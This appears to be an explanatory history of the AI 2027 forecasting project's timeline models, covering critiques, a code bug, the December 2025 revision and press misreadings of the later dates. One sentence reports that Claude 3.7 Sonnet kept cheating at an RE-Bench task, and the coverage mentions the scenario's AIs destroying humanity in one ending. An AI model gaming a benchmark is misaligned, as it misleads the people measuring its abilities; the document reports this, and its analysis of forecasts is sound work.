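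Lifland later conceded that the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at launch, or taken the time to move the story back once Kokotajlo's median had changed. Kokotajlo has second thoughts about the name, which the team chose with the help of an internal survey. He ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, as a sequel to his 2021 essay, followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions with the team had already persuaded him that the title should be short and include the year. In hindsight he thinks only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027", and he used it as an unofficial subtitle on LessWrong. The web address proposed for that choice, superintelligence2027, still included the year.

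## Spring and summer 2025: the first timeline models and their critics

Lifland and Jurkovic published two computer models with AI 2027 to estimate when the leading company would have a superhuman coder (SC). In both, a forecaster supplies a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates. The most serious criticism was about some quantities that had little data behind them but could move the date by years.

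### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler model extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for an SC. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and doubles it every 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, a figure based on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a value in between, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

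These durations are in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000. Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half is about ten doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's ten years is about sixteen. At a steady 4.5 months each, these take 45 and 73 months. The model then adds about four months for making the AI as fast and cheap as an SC must be, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than they have released. This arithmetic puts the arrival of an SC in early 2029 under Jurkovic's requirement and mid-2031 under Lifland's, yet the model's median was in 2027 for both. Its dates were earlier because it also assumed that doubling times might shrink and that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

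### Doubling times that shrink

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65. The first n doublings would take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total. As n grows, this total approaches 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite in December 2028.

After t months, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), where 6.58 is the number of 10% cuts needed to halve a doubling time. The table compares this curve with steady doubling, leaving out any speed-up from AI research.

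| Months after March 2025 | Horizon with steady doubling | Horizon with shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 1 working month | About 7,000 working years |
| 45 | 1.6 working months | Infinite |

The curves are close together for the first year, when forecasters could have compared them with new data, but very far apart two years later. Shrinking doubling times also make other disagreements matter much less. Lifland's stricter requirement takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, but less than eight months longer if it shrinks.

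The starting value also has little effect on the forecast. A Reddit user changed it in the published program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely date for an SC was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance that doubling times are already shrinking. That is reasonable, but it means the 45% he gave for that chance was a judgement about AIs with a 15-minute horizon, and he had very little evidence for it.

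The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, but after only 30 months if each takes 15% less. The April model used 10% in every run with shrinking doubling times.

### Starting from a research benchmark

Lifland gave more weight to the other model, which begins with RE-Bench. The forecasters used five of its seven tasks, dropping one of the other two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating at it. They defined saturation as an average AI score of 1.5, about what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

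An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do short, well-defined tasks that a program scores automatically. The forecasters listed what it would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the document, made its own estimates.

| What the AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
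| Complete clearly specified projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Work as fast and cheaply as an SC | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
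| Simple sum of these medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The program then shortens the estimated time to account for AI speeding up research as the gaps close. Lifland assumed that an SC would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic assumed 5.5 times. Finally, the forecasters used their judgement to adjust the results for things outside the models, such as wars and recessions.

| Median date for an SC, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
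|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| Benchmark-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three about the first gap. Its later date comes from its estimates for the remaining gaps, which add up to 62 months, compared with 24.5 for Lifland. It was especially doubtful about work without automatic scoring. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings until the score rose, but real research seldom provides a score to check.

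Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) set out FutureSearch's broader disagreements in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*. They argued that experiments can take weeks or months, which might slow research more than AI 2027 allowed. They also doubted that many companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, since OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue. Slower progress would give governments more time to intervene, which they thought might be the most important consideration. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch gives similar reasons, along with the chance that a leading company might stumble, for moving its overall date from 2032 to 2033.

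A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected to the method itself, arguing that people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, so researchers tend to find new gaps once AIs close the known ones. Someone replied on the same page that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from real work, but conceded that the history was a warning. The model includes an allowance for overlooked gaps, which Lifland set at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at almost 15. Nobody had data to choose between these estimates, and differences of this kind moved the median by four or five years within a single model.

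### titotal's objections to the date

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), on 19 June 2025, after showing Lifland a draft. It goes through the models’ reasoning and roughly 300 lines of code. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in a comment and later at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

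He mainly criticized the shrinking curve. One argument for it, made in a footnote, was that the delay between training a model and releasing it seemed to have fallen from seven months for GPT-4 to one month for Grok 3. He objected that if older models were ready long before release, the real time between generations was longer than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower. The authors agreed and withdrew the argument. He also thought the recent faster doubling could be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, and that even a lasting change might mean only a faster but constant rate.

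To show how little the past data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures, without endorsing any. In these, the superhuman coder's arrival ranged from less than a year away to never, and METR's plain exponential reached Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035.

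The authors praised this part of the critique and admitted that they had not developed their case for shrinking doubling times enough. But they concluded that they should have given this pattern more than a 45% chance. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which steady doubling never reaches. They also thought that longer tasks increasingly depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year ones requires less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones.

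The argument from infinity assumes that infinite horizons are possible. In April the authors had doubted this under METR's definition, which is based on an AI's success rate and not on whether it beats people. Even if infinite horizons are possible, the argument shows only that the curve must bend upwards eventually, while a forecast of 2027 depends on it bending soon. Lifland's revised model partly reflects this. It gives a 25% chance that doubling times are shrinking from the start, and that chance grows as horizons lengthen.

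The choice of curve matters most in the time-horizon model. In the gaps model, it mainly affects the first gap. Lifland estimated that even without the assumed curve, his revised models would put the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 above 10%. By August 2026, the forecasters could also extrapolate coding uplift, and they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that the assumed curve mattered far less for that method.

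titotal's objection to the AI speed-ups exposed an outright error. He ran the formula backwards and found that it made progress in 2025 about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithms improve only 3 to 30% faster. The program's reconstruction of past time horizons also fitted METR's data badly.

The authors traced most of this to a bug. They had meant to increase only the extra speed that AI provides, but the program increased the whole multiplier. If AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast with an SC, the halfway values are:

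- **Intended:** 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87
- **In the program:** 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

The faulty formula falls below 1 when run back in time, which would imply that earlier AI tools slowed researchers down, whereas the correct one levels off at 1. With the bug fixed, the curve with shrinking doubling times fitted past time horizons much better, and the curve with steady doubling times fitted worse. The forecasters called the better fit luck, because they hadn't checked the model against past data before publishing it.

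### How far the dates moved

Fixing the bug moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model back by about nine months. He had already made a larger revision to both models in May, before titotal published, after prompting from another reader, Peter Johnson, but it reached the website only in June. That revision moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the gaps model. The biggest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns, meaning that each further step in software takes more research effort than the last. This added 13 months to one model's median and 8 to the other's.

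With both sets of corrections, Lifland's median in the time-horizon model was November 2029, 27 months later than in April. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors called changes of this size normal and pointed to another well-known model, in which correcting an input had shifted the median to a date about ten years earlier.

That is a fair defence of making mistakes in public, but the corrections cut the model's probability for the story's date by almost half. In their first reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo had written that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it might. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one that predicted full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed less help from AI before then.

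### Objections to the presentation

Other objections did not affect the forecast date but damaged the claim to rigour. The scenario's website showed a graph of time horizons curving up to an SC in March 2027. Its caption said that each doubling became 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph left out the two earliest models METR had measured and plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes, twice its measured horizon. When titotal asked about the curve, Lifland told him that the model hadn't produced it and that it was only meant to give a rough idea.

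Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless shared versions of the graph to show how new AI systems compared with the forecast. Those comparisons could not test the model, however well the new points fitted. Lifland later plotted simulations in which an SC arrives in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve didn't represent them. The authors apologised for the curve.

The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench had a similar problem. Its upper limit of 2.0 was a guess, and when titotal fitted the limit to the data instead, the resulting curve implied that scores had almost stopped rising. The authors had good reason to reject that result, since people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. However, the simulation took its saturation dates from the forecasters' own ranges, not from the curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called the omission of these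 dates a falsehood, then found them in a table and apologised. The authors agreed that they should have explained the adjustment, and that the model might be better without RE-Bench, which was left over from a version that predated METR's horizon data.

The labels could also mislead. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* originally gave the chances that doubling times would shrink, lengthen or stay the same, without mentioning there that AI speed-ups come on top, so even the "exponential" case accelerates. In December 2025 the authors added that explanation and a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated over a disclaimer because he feared that readers unused to such forecasts would dismiss the work as useless. He also thought that printing three very different forecasts side by side already made the point. That was clear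 from the table, but the graph in the scenario showed only one line.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked titotal for engaging in such detail but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. He also mocked the economist Tyler Cowen for citing the critique as proof that the authors should have submitted AI 2027 to a journal. A commenter replied that peer review would have provided this kind of scrutiny before publication. The bug supports the commenter's point, since a reviewer might well have asked for the model to be run backwards, which is an ordinary check. The authors eventually got this scrutiny by offering to pay for it, and they gave titotal and Johnson $500 each.

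A reply on LessWrong, *The practical value of flawed models*, praises titotal's technical work but finds him much too confident in the philosophical conclusions he draws from it. titotal had written that he was most opposed to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". He offered no model of his own, because he thought precise forecasts would only make people overconfident, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

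Lifland answered with the example of a student deciding whether to go to law school, which demands a lot at the start and brings benefits over a whole career. The student relies on a forecast either way, whether by ignoring AGI, which assumes it is far away, or by avoiding all long commitments, which assumes it may be close. Lifland preferred to write the forecast down and combine an imperfect model with judgement. He agreed that people should avoid plans that would ruin them if AGI took decades, but he also wanted plans that would work if it came soon. How much effort to put into each kind of plan depends on how likely each outcome is, and titotal had declined to say how likely he thought AGI was by 2030.

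## December 2025: a new model and later dates

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two timeline models with one, the AI Futures Model, which also estimates how long takeoff would last. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April models had. The forecasters say this change came more from better modelling than from anything they had learned about AI since April. They also warn that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

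### How the model calculates research progress

The model measures AI capability in effective compute, the quantity that Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude. Effective compute is the computing power a company would need to train an equally good AI using the training methods available at a fixed date. If a company's computing power for training grows tenfold and its methods become twenty times as efficient, its effective compute grows 200-fold. The forecasters supply the growth of computing power as an input, and the model calculates how fast the methods improve.

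That depends on coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them). Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, set out the calculation in a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Humans and AIs supply coding labour together, with AIs able to do more of the tasks as effective compute grows and people concentrating on the rest. Adding coders brings diminishing returns, so the forecasters take roughly the square root, which makes a hundred times as many coders worth about as much as the same coders working ten times faster. The model then combines coding labour with computing power to get experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company gets through. The forecasters are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research if computing power stayed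 the same, and their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times.

Taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The forecasters assume that a researcher better than 99.9% of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. The remaining steps are short:

- Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput
- Growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β
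- Effective compute = computing power for training × software efficiency

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and Lifland's median value for it is 0.315. Suppose AI permanently doubles research effort while everything else keeps growing as before. Software efficiency at first grows twice as fast, but further improvements get harder and growth falls back to its old rate. By then software is about nine times as efficient as it would be without the doubling, because 2^(1/0.315) is about 9. If efficiency normally grows fivefold a year, the company stays about 16 months ahead of where it would have been.

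### Coding, then taste, then the feedback loop

The forecasters divide the model's forecast into three stages, though the same equations apply throughout. The first stage is the automation of coding. To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs, they convert METR's time-horizon trend from dates into effective compute and extend it until the horizon is long enough for an AC. They then use an S-shaped curve to estimate the share of coding tasks that AIs can do at each lower level of effective compute. One of the model's developers told Kwa that the model uses the time horizon only to estimate the AC's compute requirement, and that the team would have liked to estimate this requirement in other ways too but ran out of time.

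Lifland's median requirement for an Automated Coder (AC) is a time horizon of 125 years. In April he required only ten years for a Superhuman Coder (SC), a harder milestone. Kwa thought even three years was far more than AIs would need to automate so much coding that experiments and taste became the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed that 125 years was "complete overkill" for that purpose and used a lower figure himself.

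In the stage between an AC and a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AIs develop better research taste. This stage goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, if the AC already has fairly good taste, and if taste improves quickly as effective compute grows. In the model, AIs replace the researchers with the poorest taste first, so the early gains are small. The gains grow once everyone at the company relies on the AIs' judgement.

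After the SAR, better taste leads to better software, which increases effective compute and improves taste again. Whether this loop speeds up depends on β and on how many times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If gains in taste outweigh the growing difficulty of research, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity.

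Lifland's median for the taste gain is 0.248, less than his 0.315 for β. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(0.315/0.248 − 1)), compared with about 0.7 times in the April takeoff model. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at the April ratio and 13 years at the new one. In practice, more computing power shortens the 13 years considerably, and Lifland's uncertainty is wide. The AI Futures Project reports that the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April model.

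The 0.248 figure has weak support. Nobody had a record of AIs' research taste, so the forecasters looked at how quickly AIs had passed through the human range on other skills. One reader also objected to treating taste as a general ability. He described it as a feel for which experiments will be informative, and said that researchers get it from earlier experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If he is right, a company short of computing power for experiments can't acquire much taste by running a cleverer AI. The AI Futures Project replied that modelling how taste builds up and decays probably wouldn't change the results much. Neither side had measurements, and the length of takeoff depends heavily on who is right.

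### Why the date moved

To explain the delay, the forecasters compared the new model with the April time-horizon model, using Lifland's median value for every input. The older model gives an SC in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The table breaks down this nearly five-year difference.

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before an SC | About 2 years |
| Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour | About 1 year |
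| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

The older model gives September 2028 if its doubling times stay constant instead of shrinking, and the delay is then a little over three years. This is where the range of three to five years comes from.

The two-year shift in the top row has two causes. The April model assumed that doubling research effort would always double speed, whereas the new one includes the diminishing returns described above. The new model also gives lower values for the help that AIs provide on the way to an SC. Half of the difference in those values comes from the bug that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest comes from an overly optimistic method of filling them in. With Lifland's median inputs, AI was speeding up software research by a factor of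 only about 1.1 at the end of 2025.

Only 0.6 years of the five-year delay clearly come from new evidence, because the 80% time horizon grew more slowly over 2025 than the April model predicted. Even that figure is debatable, since it leaves out a strong result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% success rate. The year of delay from slower growth in computing power and staff may also reflect new information, but the post doesn't separate that from changes of opinion. Even if that whole year counts as evidence, modelling changes still explain most of the delay.

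Part of the delay also predates December. The summer's corrections had already moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model to November 2029. The new model's median for a superhuman coder is 2032, so it added between two and three years. The corrections were a good reason to change the forecast, but they aren't a sign that AI has slowed down.

### What the forecasters themselves expected

Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's output. Their own medians around the new year were:

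| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 (early 2032 in some later accounts) |
| AGI, meaning a TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Time from AC to superintelligence | 1.5 years | 2 years |

With Lifland's inputs, the model forecast an AC in late 2030. He added about a year and a half, mostly to account for mistakes he hadn't found and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April and was glad he had. His 80% range for an AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

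He adjusted the model's date for a TED-AI in the opposite direction, making it a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AIs that design and manufacture chips or automate the wider economy. He thought these would shorten takeoff.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had been moving their forecasts later for months before the new model was released. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029 by August 2025 and 2030 by November, when he said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median was 2033 in July, after the corrections to the April models and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Early results from the new model moved it to 2035 in November, so most of the model's effect on his forecast came before its public release.

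The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's intuition that an AC was no more than five years away. He mostly went with the model but widened his range in both directions, giving a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050. He still expected roughly the sequence of events in AI 2027, but a year or two later. As a cross-check, he gave some weight to the growth of AI revenue. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and if that kept growing about fourfold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

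Much of his date depended on how to interpret the faster growth in time horizons since 2024. He thought the most likely cause was that companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. They couldn't keep expanding it at that pace once it used most of their training budget, so he expected time horizons to grow more slowly again. With a constant doubling time and his other inputs unchanged, the model's forecast for an AC was 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time stayed at its recent pace of about four months.

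He also wrote that he would move his date earlier if horizons kept growing at the current pace or if AI revenue quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He expected private information to shift the date earlier within a few months, and he did move it earlier in April 2026.

### Whether an early date means a fast takeoff

The December model predicts longer takeoffs than the April model. With Lifland's inputs, superintelligence follows an automated coder within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. He raised these chances to 30% and 60% in his own forecast. Starting from a superhuman coder, the model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the April median of about thirteen months.

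In the model, shorter timelines are correlated with faster takeoff. Among simulations with an SC in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in April, about twice the share among all simulations. The correlation arises partly because some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after an SC. The forecasters also built part of it in by assuming that an AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste.

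Another part comes from computing power. Kwa noticed that when he made horizons grow more steadily, which delays the AC, the time from AC to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One developer then delayed the AC to about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The developer attributed this to computing power growing more slowly by then.

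Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model had this right. If an AC arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more computing power, and he could imagine an extremely fast takeoff once they have a method that works. But computing power would be growing more slowly by then, and nobody knows which effect matters more. He trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates.

### METR's simpler model

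In February 2026 Kwa checked how much the result depended on this detail. His METR research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. It doesn't use time horizons or treat taste as a separate skill.

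In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AIs can't do. If AIs can do half the tasks, human labour becomes twice as effective, and if they can do 99%, it becomes a hundred times as effective. Research speeds up much less, because it also needs computing power. With an exponent of 0.2 on labour, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold gain in effective labour makes research about 2.5 times as productive.

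The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa chose several assumptions that delay it: AIs never automate the last tasks completely, progress on some tasks can't make up for a lack of it on others, and shrinking doubling times don't speed up the growth of horizons. But he also lets computing power substitute for labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which brings the date forward. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

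Kwa's conclusion is stronger than his evidence. He spent about 15 hours on the model and took his inputs from other timeline models and from asking around. He based his projection for computing power after 2030 on the one in the AI Futures Model. The two models' similar dates show that the extra detail matters less than one might fear, but both models could share the same wrong inputs. He also couldn't test his model against the past, because AIs did very little AI research before 2025.

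His sharpest criticism concerns one input of the AI Futures Model, how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. Changing it alone can move the AC from 2028 to 2049, because the trend has to go through about 19 doublings to get from half an hour to 125 working years. At a constant 5.5 months each, Lifland's median for the current doubling time, they take almost nine years, but if each takes 10% less time than the last, they take four. In the slower case, the model also reaches years when computing power and staff grow more slowly, which delays the AC further.

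A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* found a related weakness. The paper's argument that horizons must eventually become infinite is about how the horizon changes as AIs become more capable. It is not a reason to think that automating a company's coding takes less capability than before, yet in the model a faster-rising horizon makes the AC arrive earlier.

Kokotajlo's reply to another critic partly answers both objections. He accepted that someone could reasonably reject shrinking doubling times and assume that a shorter horizon is enough for an AC. Changing both inputs together gives a much narrower range of dates than 2028 to 2049. But the 125-year horizon then has no clear meaning apart from the curve that Lifland chose to go with it.

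Kwa proposed measuring coding uplift directly and leaving out time horizons. One of the model's authors welcomed the attempt but thought Kwa's results gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that he was less certain than his model implied. The author also doubted that uplift would narrow the range of dates much, since almost nobody had reliable figures for current uplift, let alone its trend. Kwa replied that even rough guesses were informative. If AIs had done at most a fifth of the work at the start of 2025 and well over a third a year later, as he guessed, automation was rising too steeply for a date as late as 2049 to be likely. The two agreed that measured uplift could plausibly become the better basis for a forecast by the end of 2026.

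## Winter 2025–26: how officials and the press read the later dates

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added, according to the AI Futures Project, that his team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still". His usual forecast had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

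He compared real events with the story, and he also compared his November forecast with his April one. By the time the story was published, he thought events would more likely than not move more slowly than it described. Much of the confusion that winter came from treating the two comparisons as one.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, had criticised the scenario from the start. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, had seen the post and was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus also wrote that AGI was not coming in 2027 or at any time in Donald Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo agreed it probably wouldn't come this decade.

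Marcus was narrowly right about Kokotajlo, because a median of 2030 means slightly less than an even chance by the end of 2029. But that median doesn't support the flat claim that AGI will not arrive before January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A forecaster who says "around 2030" with a lot of uncertainty still gives 2027 and 2028 a real chance. Marcus read the later median as ruling out the early date, a mistake similar to that of readers who had treated the early date as a promise.

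### The Guardian story and its copies

The AI Futures Project published its new model on 31 December 2025. In early January the Guardian covered it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other outlets soon ran their own versions. Romanian outlet HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) credits the Guardian. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) both appeared on 7 January. All three cite the same two outside experts and give the same new dates, the early 2030s for autonomous coding or research and 2034 for superintelligence, so their agreement is weak evidence that several journalists had read the forecast and understood it the same way.

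The outlets reported some details differently. HotNews.ro wrote that the scenario's AIs destroy humanity by mid-2030, while TechCentral.ie wrote that they do so by the mid-2030s. eWeek put "autonomous AI research" in the early 2030s, while the other two outlets put autonomous coding there, which is an easier milestone.

The story also matched a wider shift in opinion. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), the 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin says that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that opinion swung back in the second half of the year. One reason he gives for the reversal is that these models became much better at mathematics and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told him that this had all but ruled out one route to very rapid progress. Malcolm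 Murray, one of the experts in the Guardian story, likewise said that many people had lengthened their timelines as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

Readers could easily conclude that the AI Futures Project had moved its dates for the same reason, although most of the new model's delay came from better modelling. By 29 January, when Wiblin recorded his episode, opinion was already shifting again, and many people thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code were changing the outlook for autonomous work.

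### What the coverage got wrong

On 27 January, the AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the business magazine Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident of a 2027 date. Other outlets were more careful. TechCentral.ie called the date a probabilistic estimate, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* correctly called 2027 the most likely year. eWeek attributed to Kokotajlo the view that 2027 had been "only a central estimate". Most readers would take that to mean something like a median, and Kokotajlo had just said that his median was later than 2027.

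These outlets knew the forecast was uncertain but still compared the wrong dates. They set 2027, the most likely year in April 2025, against figures from the December model that were close to medians. That comparison produces a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. In April, Lifland's most likely year was about 2027 and his median for AGI was 2031, so the same comparison would have shown a delay of about four years on the day the scenario came out. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, but still measured its "three-year delay" from 2027.

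The new figures came from the model's website, which displayed the result of one run with every input set to its median value. They weren't quite medians either, because the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs can be a noticeably different date.

"Autonomous coding" also covered two milestones. The story's date, March 2027, was for a superhuman coder, and the new date was for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone. Treating the two as the same made the delay look smaller, which partly offset the effect of confusing the mode with the median.

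The Independent gave "around 2030" as Kokotajlo's date for AGI, then reported that AI might learn to code autonomously in the 2030s. Together, these dates suggest that AI could do all white-collar work before it can take over programming. They conflict because they come from different people. The model's website opened with Lifland's settings until after the articles appeared, and the AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo expected an Automated Coder in late 2029 and superintelligence about a year and a half later. That would put superintelligence in roughly 2031, not 2034, although adding medians gives only an approximate date.

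The AI Futures Project's list of errors omitted the plainest one, the suggestion that it had postponed a forecast of human extinction. The Guardian's headline announced a delay to the possible destruction of humanity, and the Daily Mirror offered to reveal "exactly how long is left". The December model gives no date for human extinction, as eWeek, HotNews.ro and the Independent reported. Extinction happens in only one of the original scenario's two endings, and the team had never forecast a date for it outside the story.

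### How far the dates had moved

The AI Futures Project's reply includes a history of both men's medians for AGI, which allows a fair comparison.

| When the forecaster gave the date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | No new figure | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | No new figure |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

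Where a forecaster had named only a year, Lifland counted it as the middle of that year. His own apparent move from 2035 in November to January 2035 may therefore be no more than rounding. On the same convention, the changes since April look like this beside the one in the headlines:

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, as the press reported it | December 2027, from the story | 2034, from the model with Lifland's settings | About 6.5 years |
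| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI against his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI, old and new | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI, old and new | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |

Both men had moved their dates substantially later, so the press was right about the direction. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" falls between the actual shifts in their two forecasts and matches the low end of the team's own comparison of its old and new models. But the same sentence gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which the article had earlier placed in 2027, and readers had no way to reconcile that seven-year gap with a three-year delay. Using Kokotajlo's own expectations instead of Lifland's settings removes about half of the seven-year gap.

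The dates in the authors' record are not exactly comparable either. Kokotajlo's entry for April 2025 is based on a statement about his median for "the intelligence explosion", while the January figure is for a TED-AI. If he meant the start of the explosion, his April median for AGI was probably somewhat later than the table shows, so he moved it by less than two and a half years.

Over a longer period, "delay" describes Kokotajlo's forecasts better than Lifland's. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was roughly back where it had been in late 2020. Lifland's median had been 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in July 2022, when he admitted he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, in mathematics and general knowledge. After nine months of moving it later, his median was still fifteen years earlier than in mid-2022.

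### How much of the confusion the authors caused

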